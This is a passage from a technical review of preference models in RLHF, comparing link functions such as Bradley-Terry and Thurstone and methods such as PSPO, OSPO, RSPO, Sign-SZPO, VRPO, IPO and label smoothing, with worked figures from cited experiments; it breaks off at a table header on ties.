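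The fitted curve is a staircase, flat on each step, so a small change in the policy may leave the loss unchanged, while a slightly larger one reorders the pairs and changes the curve. Kallus describes the resulting loss surface as rough. To get useful gradients for a language model, he had to smooth the staircase and mix in 5% of a logistic curve. His theory shows that PSPO reaches the optimal policy with enough data, but it gives no convergence rate and so no estimate of how much data is enough.

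The orthogonalised version, OSPO, replaces the staircase with a local average. To estimate the probability at a given $t$, it takes the other pairs with similar values of $t$ and computes the share in which the annotator chose $y_1$, giving the nearest pairs the most weight. It then trains the policy with this estimate in place of σ. Errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy, so halving them cuts that effect to roughly a quarter. If the true curve is smooth enough, estimating it adds nothing to the leading term of the error bound.

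OSPO can learn a policy that reverses every preference, because its local average does not have to increase with $t$ and such a policy predicts the labels exactly as well as the correct one. Kallus resolves this after training by checking whether $t$ correlates positively with the labels and flipping the sign of $t$ if it does not. On a language model, OSPO also has to estimate the curve from a buffer of $t$ values that earlier versions of the policy produced.

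Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating a curve by comparing one comparison with another. Suppose an annotator chose $y_1$ in one pair and $y_0$ in another. Under any increasing link function, $t$ should tend to be higher in the first pair, and RSPO maximises how often this is so. The practical version assumes that the link function treats the two answers symmetrically. Let $s_i$ be the implied reward of the winner in comparison $i$ minus that of the loser, up to the factor β. For each pair of comparisons the loss is

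$$\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\big),$$

whereas DPO uses $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$ for each comparison separately. A batch of $B$ comparisons gives $B^2$ terms, so each label contributes many times.

RSPO is the easiest of the three to train, but its guarantee is weaker. For one fairly flexible class of policies, Kallus's bound on the policy error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO. These are worst-case figures, and the one for RSPO applies to a version that counts correctly ordered pairs directly. That count has no useful gradient, so the practical version uses the logistic loss above instead, which makes it less independent of the logistic curve.

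All three methods still require the same link function for every prompt. Kallus argues that if annotators are noisier on some prompts than on others, the labels may reveal little beyond which answer in each pair is better. The theory also requires that the network be able to represent the optimal policy. His synthetic test met this condition by design, since the trained networks had the same architecture as the one that defined the reward.

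### From the synthetic test to a language model

Kallus repeated the comparison with the language model Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote two answers to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. He rescaled the reward differences to a standard deviation of 1 and generated labels from the same family of curves, without the factor of 4.

| Method | Synthetic test | Qwen3 test |
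|---|---|---|
| DPO | Good at s = 0, then worsened | Similar to the others at s = 0, then worsened |
| PSPO | Lower reward, but nearly flat as s rose | More robust than DPO, but noisy |
| OSPO | Best at every s | More robust than DPO, but noisy |
| RSPO | Robust at small s, worse at large s | More robust than DPO, and the most stable alternative |

Kallus says that the language-model results should be read qualitatively, and the experiment's design supports that caution. He ran four replications, and each training run used only 400 labels (25 updates with 16 comparisons each). He evaluated each policy on 64 prompts from the same set that supplied the training pairs.

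Without the factor 4, the formula also departs much less from Bradley-Terry for the same value of $s$. The table gives the probability of choosing the better answer under each version of the formula.

| True reward difference | Synthetic, s = 0 | Synthetic, s = 1.5 | Qwen3, s = 0 | Qwen3, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 51% | 62% | 57% |
| 1 | 98% | 56% | 73% | 65% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
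| 3 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

In the last column, Bradley-Terry would estimate the difference of 2 as 2.2 times the difference of 1, close to the true ratio. The two-prompt calculation above then gives a loss of about 0.1% instead of 8%. Shifts of this size mainly make the labels noisier and leave the curve nearly logistic. All the methods trained on equally noisy labels, so noise alone does not explain why DPO fell behind. But some methods may learn better than others from noisy labels in 25 updates, which could explain part of the gap. A control run on equally noisy logistic labels would separate this effect from the effect of the wrong link function.

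### A method that needs only the direction

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) discards the size of preferences altogether. Its algorithm adds a small random change to the policy's parameters and collects behaviour from the old and the changed policy. An annotator says which behaviour is better, and a majority vote decides if there are several comparisons. The parameters move in the direction of the change if the changed policy wins and in the opposite direction if it loses. With enough votes, any increasing link function that treats the two sides symmetrically gives the same direction.

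Zhang and Ying's earlier method, ZPG, uses similar random changes but inverts an assumed link function to estimate how much better one policy is. A wrong link function distorts the length of its steps but not their direction. Sign-SZPO avoids that distortion but needs more data. The part of its error bound that comes from noisy votes shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per step, so halving that part takes 16 times as many comparisons. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is discouraging for language models.

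The experiments use HalfCheetah and Hopper, control tasks in which simulated robots earn reward for their movement, rather than language models. Zhang and Ying generated preference labels from either a logistic link function or a linear one limited to values between 0 and 1. For the methods that need a link function, they assumed the logistic one in both cases. The table gives the final policy's average return over 50 random seeds.

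| Method | Assumes a link function | HalfCheetah, logistic → linear labels | Hopper, logistic → linear labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | No | 1,589 → 1,542 | 3,055 → 3,006 |
| ZPG | Yes | 1,734 → 1,346 | 3,079 → 2,831 |
| Online DPO | Yes | 537 → 305 | 1,250 → 1,213 |
| Reward model, then PPO | Yes | 9 → −37 | 195 → 195 |
| Evolution strategy | No | 169 → 224 | 1,858 → 1,443 |

ZPG was slightly ahead when its assumed link function was correct, but lost 22% of its return on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper when it was wrong. Sign-SZPO lost 3% and 2%, respectively. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's larger losses to the mismatch between the assumed and actual link functions. The mismatch may not be the only cause, because the evolution strategy's return on Hopper also fell by 22%. That method keeps whichever randomly altered policy the annotator prefers and assumes no link function. Changing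 the link function also changes how often the simulated annotator picks the worse behaviour, which can hurt even such a method. In the published version of the paper, Zhang and Ying describe the experiments as proof-of-concept support for the theory, not as validation with human annotators.

### Does a separate reward model help?

Theory gives little reason to expect that fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning is less sensitive to the link function than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same Bradley-Terry likelihood and KL-penalised objective that the two-stage method uses, so with unlimited data and flexible enough networks, a wrong link function would lead both to the same policy. They can differ when data or network capacity is limited. A separate reward model also lets the developer reshape the rewards before optimisation, or use best-of-N, which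 needs only the order of the rewards.

The experiments on control tasks give no good evidence that reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning suffers less than DPO when the link function is wrong. Online DPO lost 43% of its return on HalfCheetah under the linear labels, but only 3% on Hopper, which is within the uncertainty of the estimates. The reward model followed by PPO changed little in absolute terms, but it had almost no return to lose. Every method started from a policy trained to imitate expert behaviour, and PPO made that policy worse even when the link function was correct. Zhang and Ying found that PPO kept raising the learned reward while the true return fell, so errors in the reward model outweighed any effect of the link function.

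### Keeping the wrong model and reducing its variance

If the preference model is wrong, its best-fitting parameters depend on the mix of answer pairs in the data, whereas a correct model's do not. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) accept that the model may be wrong and try to limit this dependence.

Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and their labels come from Kallus's synthetic formula at $s=1.5$. Annotators then prefer the better of two neighbouring answers 56% of the time and the best answer to the worst 94% of the time. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce both figures. With equal numbers of labels on each of the three pairs, the closest fit predicts 68% and 82%. The fitted scores move closer together as the share of neighbouring pairs in the sample grows. This sensitivity to the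 sample adds variance to the trained policy.

The method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), uses a second and more flexible preference model to remove some of that variance. The developer first trains this auxiliary model on the same comparisons. It may be a general preference model, which scores pairs directly. Let ℓ be the usual loss on a pair with its recorded label, and let $m$ be the loss the pair would have on average if its label came from the auxiliary model. VRPO minimises the average over the dataset of

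$$\ell(\text{pair},\text{label})-m(\text{pair})+\mathbb{E}_{\text{new pairs}}\big[m(\text{new pair})\big].$$

The new pairs come from the starting model, which can generate as many as the developer wants without human labels. If the original pairs came from the same model, the last two terms cancel on average, so the target of the fit does not change. In a given dataset they do not cancel exactly, and the difference corrects for an unrepresentative mix of pairs.

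Ye and colleagues split the policy's expected shortfall in reward into a part due to the wrong model, a part due to variance, and a smaller remainder. VRPO reduces the variance but doesn't change the part due to the wrong model. It therefore makes better use of limited data when the link function is wrong, but with unlimited data it would arrive at the same imperfect policy as the ordinary method.

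The reported gains are still large. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Across five sampling temperatures, VRPO's win rate was 78–81% against DPO and 53–64% against the strongest alternative, a DPO variant for noisy labels called Dr. DPO. The researchers built VRPO on a version of DPO with a hinge loss, which penalises a pair only while the winner's margin is too small. That version alone had a win rate of 40–46% against ordinary DPO, so the hinge loss does not explain the gains. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was 93.0% for VRPO, 92.2% for Dr. DPO and 83.9% for DPO.

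These win rates are weak evidence about the link function, because the experiment did not vary it. In a separate test on film reviews, Ye and colleagues generated the labels from Bradley-Terry itself, so the assumed link function was correct, and VRPO still earned more reward than DPO. They suspect that the reward implied by DPO's policy was too inflexible to match the true one, which is a different kind of misspecification.

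How strongly each method optimises may also matter. In the film-review test, DPO stayed much closer to the starting model than VRPO did at the same β. Ye and colleagues therefore also ran DPO at lower values of β, and VRPO kept its advantage at equal KL divergence. On the dialogue data, they used default settings for every method and compared win rates without matching the divergence, so some of VRPO's margin there may come from moving further from the starting model.

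### How close are the simulations to human choice?

Kallus's formula could describe an annotator who adds a bonus of $s$ to one of the two answers at random, for example to whichever appears on the left after the developer has shuffled the order. Position bias of this kind is plausible, but not at the strongest setting in the synthetic test, $s=1.5$, where the annotator would choose the left-hand answer 99.8% of the time when the two were equally good. Without the factor 4, the figure would be 82%. The synthetic test is best read as a stress test, and its results at small $s$ are more relevant to RLHF than those at large $s$.

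The evidence from human labels is indirect. Ye and colleagues treat Bradley-Terry as misspecified on the Anthropic data because two earlier groups trained on it with losses that allow for flipped labels, and both got their best results when they assumed that 10% of labels were flipped. Taken literally, this implies a link function that levels off at 10% and 90% instead of approaching 0% and 100%. Kallus's curve is different, since it departs from the logistic mostly in the middle. That the assumption improved the trained policy is also weak evidence about annotators, because it may help simply by preventing overfitting. Ye and colleagues list it as unclear whether Bradley-Terry holds for the Reddit summarisation data.

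None of these experiments estimates the link function from human choices, and Whitfill and Slocum's payment data don't provide an estimate either. PSPO and OSPO could help, since both estimate the link function as a by-product of training. A developer could run them on human comparisons and check whether a logistic curve fits held-out labels as well as the estimated curve does. The check would need many comparisons, including lopsided ones, to distinguish curves as similar as the logistic and the normal.

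## Why does the choice matter more when preferences are nearly unanimous?

The logistic and normal curves are hard to tell apart where annotators are divided, but they diverge as agreement approaches 100%. The table shows the reward gap that each of four link functions assigns to a given share of choices, divided by the gap it assigns to a 75% share. In the linear model, the probability rises in a straight line with the reward gap until it reaches 100%. The Cauchy model assumes errors with very heavy tails.

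| Share choosing the better answer | Linear | Thurstone | Bradley-Terry | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 32 |
| 99.9% | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 318 |
| 99.99% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 3,183 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each tenfold drop in the share of people who disagree with the majority adds about 2.3 to the reward gap between the two responses. Under Thurstone's model, each such drop adds less than the one before. The gap grows by 1.04 when agreement rises from 90% to 99%, but by only 0.63 when it rises from 99.9% to 99.99%.

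In the earlier example of the poems and the medical question, the two policies matched at a 75% preference. If agreement on the medical answers rises from 99% to 99.9%, the Bradley-Terry policy gives the worse answer 0.10% of the time and the Thurstone policy 0.65%. The difference could matter if the worse answer is dangerous.

Preference data can rarely determine the size of the reward gap when preferences are nearly unanimous. If 99.9% of people prefer one response to another, there is a 37% chance that nobody in a sample of 1,000 will dissent, which makes the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap infinite. The estimate is 6.9 with one dissenter and 5.8 with three. When each pair has only one label, the estimated size of such a gap depends almost entirely on the assumed preference model and on whatever stops the training.

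### Small changes near certainty

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how an error on one pair spreads to others. Suppose a dataset compares answer i with k and k with j, but never i with j. Because reward differences add up, a link function $g$ implies

$$p_{ij}=g\big(g^{-1}(p_{ik})+g^{-1}(p_{kj})\big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that an annotator prefers i to j. Xu and Kankanhalli call $p_{ij}$ M-sensitive to $p_{ik}$ wherever $|\partial p_{ij}/\partial p_{ik}|>M$. If M is 10, a small error in the first prediction becomes an error more than ten times as large in the second.

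In the paper's example, annotators prefer i to k 99% of the time and k to j 2% of the time. Two training runs fit the second figure exactly but miss the first by about one percentage point, with one estimating 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply along the chain. The first run implies odds of 9,999 × 0.0204, or 204 to 1, that i beats j, a probability of 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) The second run implies odds of 49 × 0.0204, or almost exactly even, a probability of 0.501. At the dataset's values, the derivative of the i-over-j probability with respect to the i-over-k probability is 22.

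The training loss barely penalizes the lower estimate. On the pair i and k, the average logistic loss is only 0.003 higher for an estimated probability of 0.9801 than for the correct 0.99.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth, symmetric link function that rises strictly from 0 to 1 has regions of unlimited sensitivity. The derivative is the curve's slope at the i–j reward difference divided by its slope at the i–k difference, so it grows without limit as the second slope approaches zero in the tail. Thurstone's model reduces this sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, its derivative is 14 and its two predictions are 0.952 and 0.501. The theorem doesn't cover the linear model, which reaches 0 and 1 at finite reward differences, and its predictions move only from 0.520 to 0.500.

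In the example, a probability of 0.9999 means that one annotator in 10,000 disagrees, and 0.9801 means that about one in 50 does. If that difference is real, a preference model should draw different conclusions from the two probabilities. Sensitivity to the difference does harm when the data cannot distinguish the two cases, which is usually true in RLHF.

Xu and Kankanhalli also compare Bradley-Terry with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends it to rankings of several answers. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as repeatedly choosing the best remaining answer, with each answer's probability of being chosen proportional to $e^{r}$. Xu and Kankanhalli measure the area of the M-sensitive region in the plane of the two input probabilities. For Bradley-Terry, this area is 0.074 at M = 2 and 0.003 at M = 10. For rankings of three or more answers, it is always smaller, at most $1/(6M^2)$, which is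 0.042 at M = 2 and 0.002 at M = 10. They conclude that longer rankings make preference models more robust, although such rankings cost more to collect.

That conclusion applies to the probability of a complete ranking. With the same scores, Plackett-Luce gives the same probability as Bradley-Terry for any two answers, so its formula does not make the rewards themselves more robust. Rankings may still help because an annotator who ranks i, j and k has compared i with j directly.

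### Does the sensitivity appear in trained language models?

Xu and Kankanhalli wrote synthetic questions about whether the model preferred dogs, cats or birds. For every ordering of the three animals, they made datasets in which the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0% to 100%, in steps of five percentage points. No example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO, using three random seeds, and asked each trained model for its preference 200 times.

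The models' preference between the first and third animals jumped from near 0% to near 100% after comparatively small changes in the data. Zephyr-7B-alpha behaved similarly. The jumps largely disappeared when the first animal beat the second only half the time, which supports the claim that dominant preferences contributed to them.

The match with the theory is loose, however. Under Bradley-Terry, most of the rise, from 0% to 84%, should occur within the first five-point step. Xu and Kankanhalli report that some large changes fell outside the sensitive regions, and they suggest that the models' existing biases and optimisation difficulties were the cause. DPO may also have sharpened the results, because at the β they used, 0.1, the optimal policy turns a 60% preference into a 98% one if it starts from even odds.

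### When labels leave no doubt

Xu and Kankanhalli's examples do not include complete agreement. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where annotators always choose $y$ over $y'$. Bradley-Terry can then match the data only with an infinite reward gap. Dividing that gap by β, the weight on the KL penalty, leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never produces $y'$, however large β is.

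Small samples can make preferences look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of annotators would choose $y$, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards on such a pair, though in smaller and smaller steps.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect near-unanimous preferences to cause fewer problems for reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning than for DPO. In practice the reward network underfits, partly because developers regularise it, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward network, so it loses this benefit. The argument is strongest when a model can fit each pair separately. A network that shares weights across similar pairs with conflicting labels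 cannot make every gap infinite, although a large network may memorise many of the pairs.

Their remedy begins with a more general objective. Let μ be the policy that supplied the answers for comparison, and let Ψ be any non-decreasing function. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If Bradley-Terry holds, choosing $\Psi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives the same optimal policy as standard RLHF and DPO. This function has no upper limit, and it increases nearly six times as much when a preference rises from 99% to 99.9% as when one rises from 50% to 60%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(p)=p$, so the quantity to maximise is the policy's win rate against μ, which cannot exceed 1.

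By the same reasoning as for the standard objective, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$, where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the win rate of $y$ against answers from μ. For two answers, let $t$ again be the difference between their log-ratios, $\log\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The optimal policy satisfies

$$t(y,y')=\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}.$$

A developer could train the policy to minimise the squared error in this equation, but a dataset contains individual labels and not win rates. Let $I$ be 1 if the annotator chose $y$ and 0 otherwise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that replacing the difference in win rates with $I$ adds only a constant to the expected squared error, provided that both answers are independent samples from μ. Each comparison then counts twice, once with the winner first and a target of 1/β, and once with the loser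 first and a target of 0. Averaging the two terms gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(t-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+t^2\Big]=\Big(t-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant},$$

where $t$ now compares the winner with the loser. The squared term is the IPO loss. It gives $t$ a finite target of 1/(2β) and penalises the policy for overshooting it.

When the starting model and μ each produce two answers equally often and annotators always prefer one, the IPO policy gives the better answer with probability σ(0.5/β). This is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's probability approaches 100% at both values. If the developer sets IPO's β to match the earlier policies at a 75% preference, IPO gives the worse answer about 10% of the time when 99.9% of annotators reject it, compared with 0.1% for Bradley-Terry.

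Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three actions, with one label for each pair. The first action beat both others, and the second beat the third. DPO put all its probability on the first action at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform starting policy when β was large. At β = 1, the IPO optimum gives the actions probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. This is the same policy that quantile rewards produced earlier for three ranked answers, because an answer's win rate against the starting model is essentially its quantile when the better answer always wins. They adjusted only a table of three numbers in this experiment and left language models to future work.

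### What a finite target costs

Training toward a bounded target can leave a model still giving the worse answer a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens even at zero IPO loss if the starting model's log-probability for the losing answer exceeds that for the winning answer by more than 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, the threshold is 5, which means the losing answer starts out $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the winning one. Total log-probabilities of long texts can easily differ by more than 5, so a developer who wants to remove a harmful habit may need a smaller β.

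IPO also constrains the model less than its objective suggests, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities. Both probabilities can fall while the ratio stays on target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the KL penalty can fail for this reason when comparisons cover too few answers to determine a unique policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues guarantee a unique solution only when μ covers every answer the starting model can produce.

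### Curvature and coverage

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, offer a second argument for the squared loss. Suppose training ends with a loss that is ε above the minimum. Their bound on the policy's KL divergence from the ideal policy has the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}.$$

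Here $c$ is the curvature of the loss near its minimum, $R$ limits the size of $t$, and $C$ is larger when the dataset poorly covers the answers that the ideal policy would give. If the loss is nearly flat, two very different policies can have almost the same loss. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss flattens exponentially as $t$ grows. The curvature bound for the probit loss also depends on the range of $t$.

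The squared loss recovers the true reward differences only if annotators follow a linear link function, because its best prediction for a pair is linear in the preference probability. Agarwal and colleagues consider this assumption less realistic than Bradley-Terry, but rely on their experiment to show that the benefits of the squared loss outweigh this drawback.

That experiment used the Reddit summarisation task to train a T5 model with 770 million parameters. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained model's summaries with the starting model's. Each loss was tested with β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The table describes the versions that measure $t$ relative to the starting model, which correspond to DPO and IPO.

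| | Logistic loss (DPO) | Squared loss (IPO) |
|---|---|---|
| β reported | 0.1, the best of the three | 0.5, with no significant difference |
| Average $t$ at the end of training | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Curvature at that point | 0.00066 | 2.0 |
| Preference over the starting model | Peaked at 2,000 steps, then collapsed | Peaked at a similar time, then stayed stable |

With β at 0.1, a log-ratio difference of 73.2 on a typical training pair implies a 99.93% preference probability. People often disagree about which of two summaries is better, so this near-certainty probably came from fitting individual labels. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected summaries fell sharply under the logistic loss and only mildly under the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this fall caused the collapse.

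The measurements agree with the direction of the theory but do not test the size of the bound. At $R=73.2$, the factor $e^R$ exceeds $10^{31}$, so the bound gives no useful information about the actual policy. A proof in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports part of the argument, since its logistic curvature constant also shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. However, changing the loss cannot repair poor coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that every method restricted to a fixed dataset depends on coverage in the worst case.

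Squared loss is not better in every kind of reinforcement learning. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies algorithms that predict future costs from a fixed dataset of n samples. When those costs are small, its error bound shrinks as 1/n for cross-entropy, a loss closely related to the logistic one, but only as 1/√n for squared loss.

### Could early stopping, label smoothing or a larger β do the same work?

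Developers already have ways to keep gaps finite, such as early stopping, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge can limit overfitting. In the summarisation experiment, models trained with the two losses improved at a similar rate at first, and the logistic run was at its best after 2,000 steps. Saving that checkpoint would have avoided the collapse. The squared loss mainly made the stopping point less critical, much as Fu and colleagues found for their bounded reward under PPO.

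A larger β limits how far the policy moves before the logistic loss becomes flat. A 99.93% implied preference corresponds to a $t$ of 73 at β = 0.1 but only 7.3 at β = 1. However, Agarwal and colleagues got their best logistic results at β = 0.1, so larger values did not help within the range they tested. A larger β also shrinks the response to moderate and extreme preferences by the same factor, and with deterministic labels and unlimited training it only delays the problem.

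Label smoothing acts more directly on the tail. The developer replaces a label of 1 with 1 − s and a label of 0 with s, so that the loss on a pair becomes

$$-(1-s)\log\sigma(\beta t)-s\log\sigma(-\beta t).$$

The smoothed DPO loss has its minimum at $\beta t=\log\frac{1-s}{s}$, which is about 2.2 for s = 0.1. Smoothed DPO therefore has a finite target, like IPO, and for this s the two targets are equal if IPO uses a β about 4.4 times smaller. When the policy overshoots the target, smoothed DPO corrects it less strongly than IPO does, because the gradient of its loss with respect to βt levels off at s, while the gradient of IPO's squared loss keeps growing.

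Even slight smoothing can matter more than the choice between the logistic and normal curves. With s at 1%, the Bradley-Terry gap for a 99.9% preference falls from 6.3 to 4.2 times the gap for a 75% preference, below the 4.6 times that Thurstone's model gives without smoothing. With s at 10%, the ratio is 2.6. These figures follow from the formula. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not include smoothing, so it doesn't show whether smoothed DPO would have been as stable as IPO.

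### Safety refusals and other lopsided choices

Near-unanimous preferences are plausible when one answer is clearly unacceptable, such as complying with a dangerous request instead of refusing it, or when the answer can be checked. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024), which trains models to cite evidence for their statements, asserts that deterministic preference "occurs in most cases". Simulations can also create unanimity by design, as Gao and colleagues did with noise-free labels.

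The best available evidence on safety data comes from reward models and does not measure agreement among people. Xu and Kankanhalli used two reward models to score 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave the annotator's choice a probability below 10% or at least 90% on 57% of pairs, and a smaller DeBERTa model did so on 18%. Many of the Nemotron model's confident predictions contradicted the label, since it gave the annotator's choice a probability below 5% on 14% of pairs.

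Xu and Kankanhalli also constructed a refusal example in which a user asks for a poison and the reward model strongly prefers a reply that asks why to one that gives detailed help. They then added a sentence to the reply that asks why, saying the assistant is unsure whether it wants to answer. That reply's predicted win rate against the detailed help fell only from 99.9% to 98.2%. Against a shorter reply that still offered some help, its win rate fell from 95% to 44%, which made the partly compliant reply the preferred one.

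The added sentence had cut the reward by about 3.3, but little of that change was visible in the first comparison because both probabilities were close to 100%. Xu and Kankanhalli built this one example to show the effect, so it isn't evidence of how often such reversals occur. It does show that a model can be highly accurate on obvious refusal pairs despite large errors in reward.

One suggestion is to accept the sensitivity in models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and to weaken dominant preferences in general-purpose models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in safety training, on the grounds that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL penalty. But IPO's bounded target also limits how strongly training suppresses an answer that nearly everyone rejects. For dangerous advice, a developer may want the extreme odds that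 Bradley-Terry produces.

The right choice of preference model depends on whether annotators are nearly unanimous or only appear to be because each pair has one label. Repeated judgements of the same pair could show which is true. About 50 judgements would usually distinguish a 90% preference from a 99% one, but distinguishing 99% from 99.9% would take about 500.

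## Do noisy labels, ties and graded ratings call for different models?

An ordinary preference label records only which of two answers an annotator chose. The annotator may have chosen wrongly, found the answers equally good, or found one far better. Researchers have proposed special losses for each case. Many proposals also change what annotators record, so an improvement may come from the extra information rather than the loss.

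### Noisy choices

Bradley-Terry already allows for annotators making more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. A different model is needed for mistakes that are equally common however far apart the answers are, such as a slip of the mouse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which means they choose the worse answer 5% of the time even when the gap is huge. If 94% of annotators choose the better answer, plain Bradley-Terry gives a reward gap of 2.75, and the version with random answering gives 4.49.

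The classification method of Sun and colleagues uses the predicted log-odds that an answer won its comparison as the reward. The classifier isn't given the rival answer, so it estimates how often an answer beats the rivals it typically meets. In the earlier example, 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, so under Bradley-Terry 96% would prefer A to C. If all three pairs are equally common, A wins 86% of its comparisons, B 57.5% and C 7%. The log-odds of these figures put A 1.49 above B and B 2.92 above C, compared with true gaps of 1.10 and 2.20. Both gaps are about a third larger than the true ones, so the relative spacing is almost the same.

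This works because the three answers are compared with similar rivals. Suppose instead that the data compare A only with B, and C only with D, and that A and C win. The classifier then learns to score C above B, even if B is the better answer. A network that scores answers from their text may correct some of these errors, because similar answers appear in other pairs.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without supervised fine-tuning, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. A gold reward model labelled the pairs, choosing the better answer with a probability equal to the logistic function of an accuracy setting times the difference in gold reward. Six values of that setting gave error rates from 5% to 38%. For each test prompt, each trained reward model then picked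 the answer it scored highest out of 500, and the researchers measured the improvement in gold reward.

Classification usually gave a larger improvement than Bradley-Terry, and its lead grew as the labels got noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. In a separate test with accuracy held fixed, classification did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

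The simulated annotators followed Bradley-Terry exactly in every run, so a wrong link function can't explain why the Bradley-Terry model did worse than classification when it did. The difference must come from how well each method learns from a limited number of noisy labels. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but classification's target is averaged over many rival responses, which makes it less extreme and may make it harder to overfit.

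The error rate in human labels is probably near the crossover. In the check by Fu and colleagues described earlier, two people agreed on 78% of pairs. If both made independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, that rate would be about 13%, just on the side of the crossover that favours classification. But this estimate counts every disagreement as a mistake, and people may have different preferences.

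Two features of the study limit what it implies for RLHF. The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took fixed numerical representations of the text as input, whereas developers normally train the whole language model. Sun and colleagues also used best-of-500 sampling and ran no reinforcement learning. Best-of-500 depends only on the order of the rewards, but under a KL penalty their spacing can matter too, and a classifier's rewards could be spaced differently from Bradley-Terry's.

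The noise also depends on which answers a developer chooses to compare. If the gold rewards of answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, annotators with an accuracy setting of 1 label 67.5% of random pairs correctly. Making the rewards about three times as spread out raises this to 84%, and making the annotators more sensitive by the same factor has the same effect.

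Sun and colleagues increased the spread by comparing answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models trained with either objective. This helped most when the two answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. In that case, reward models trained on ordinary comparisons often failed to raise the gold reward. Comparisons across prompts made little difference when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt.

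A gold reward model can compare a poem with a tax calculation because it gives each a number. But if it was trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt, Bradley-Terry left the level of its rewards on each prompt arbitrary, and some labels for pairs that span two prompts may reflect those arbitrary levels. People did not make any such comparisons in the experiment.

### Ties

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended Bradley-Terry to ties in 1967. In their model, an annotator declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α. With $d$ as the reward gap between the first and second answers,

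$$P(\text{first wins})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{second wins})=\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

$$P(\text{tie})=\sigma(d+\alpha)-\sigma(d-\alpha).$$

At α = 0 ties disappear and the model is Bradley-Terry. At α = 0.5, annotators call 24% of equally good pairs a tie.

Many developers discard ties. The table shows the resulting Bradley-Terry estimates if annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with α = 0.5. The last column instead counts a tie as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did.

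| True reward gap | Share of ties | Inferred gap, ties discarded | Inferred gap, ties as half votes |
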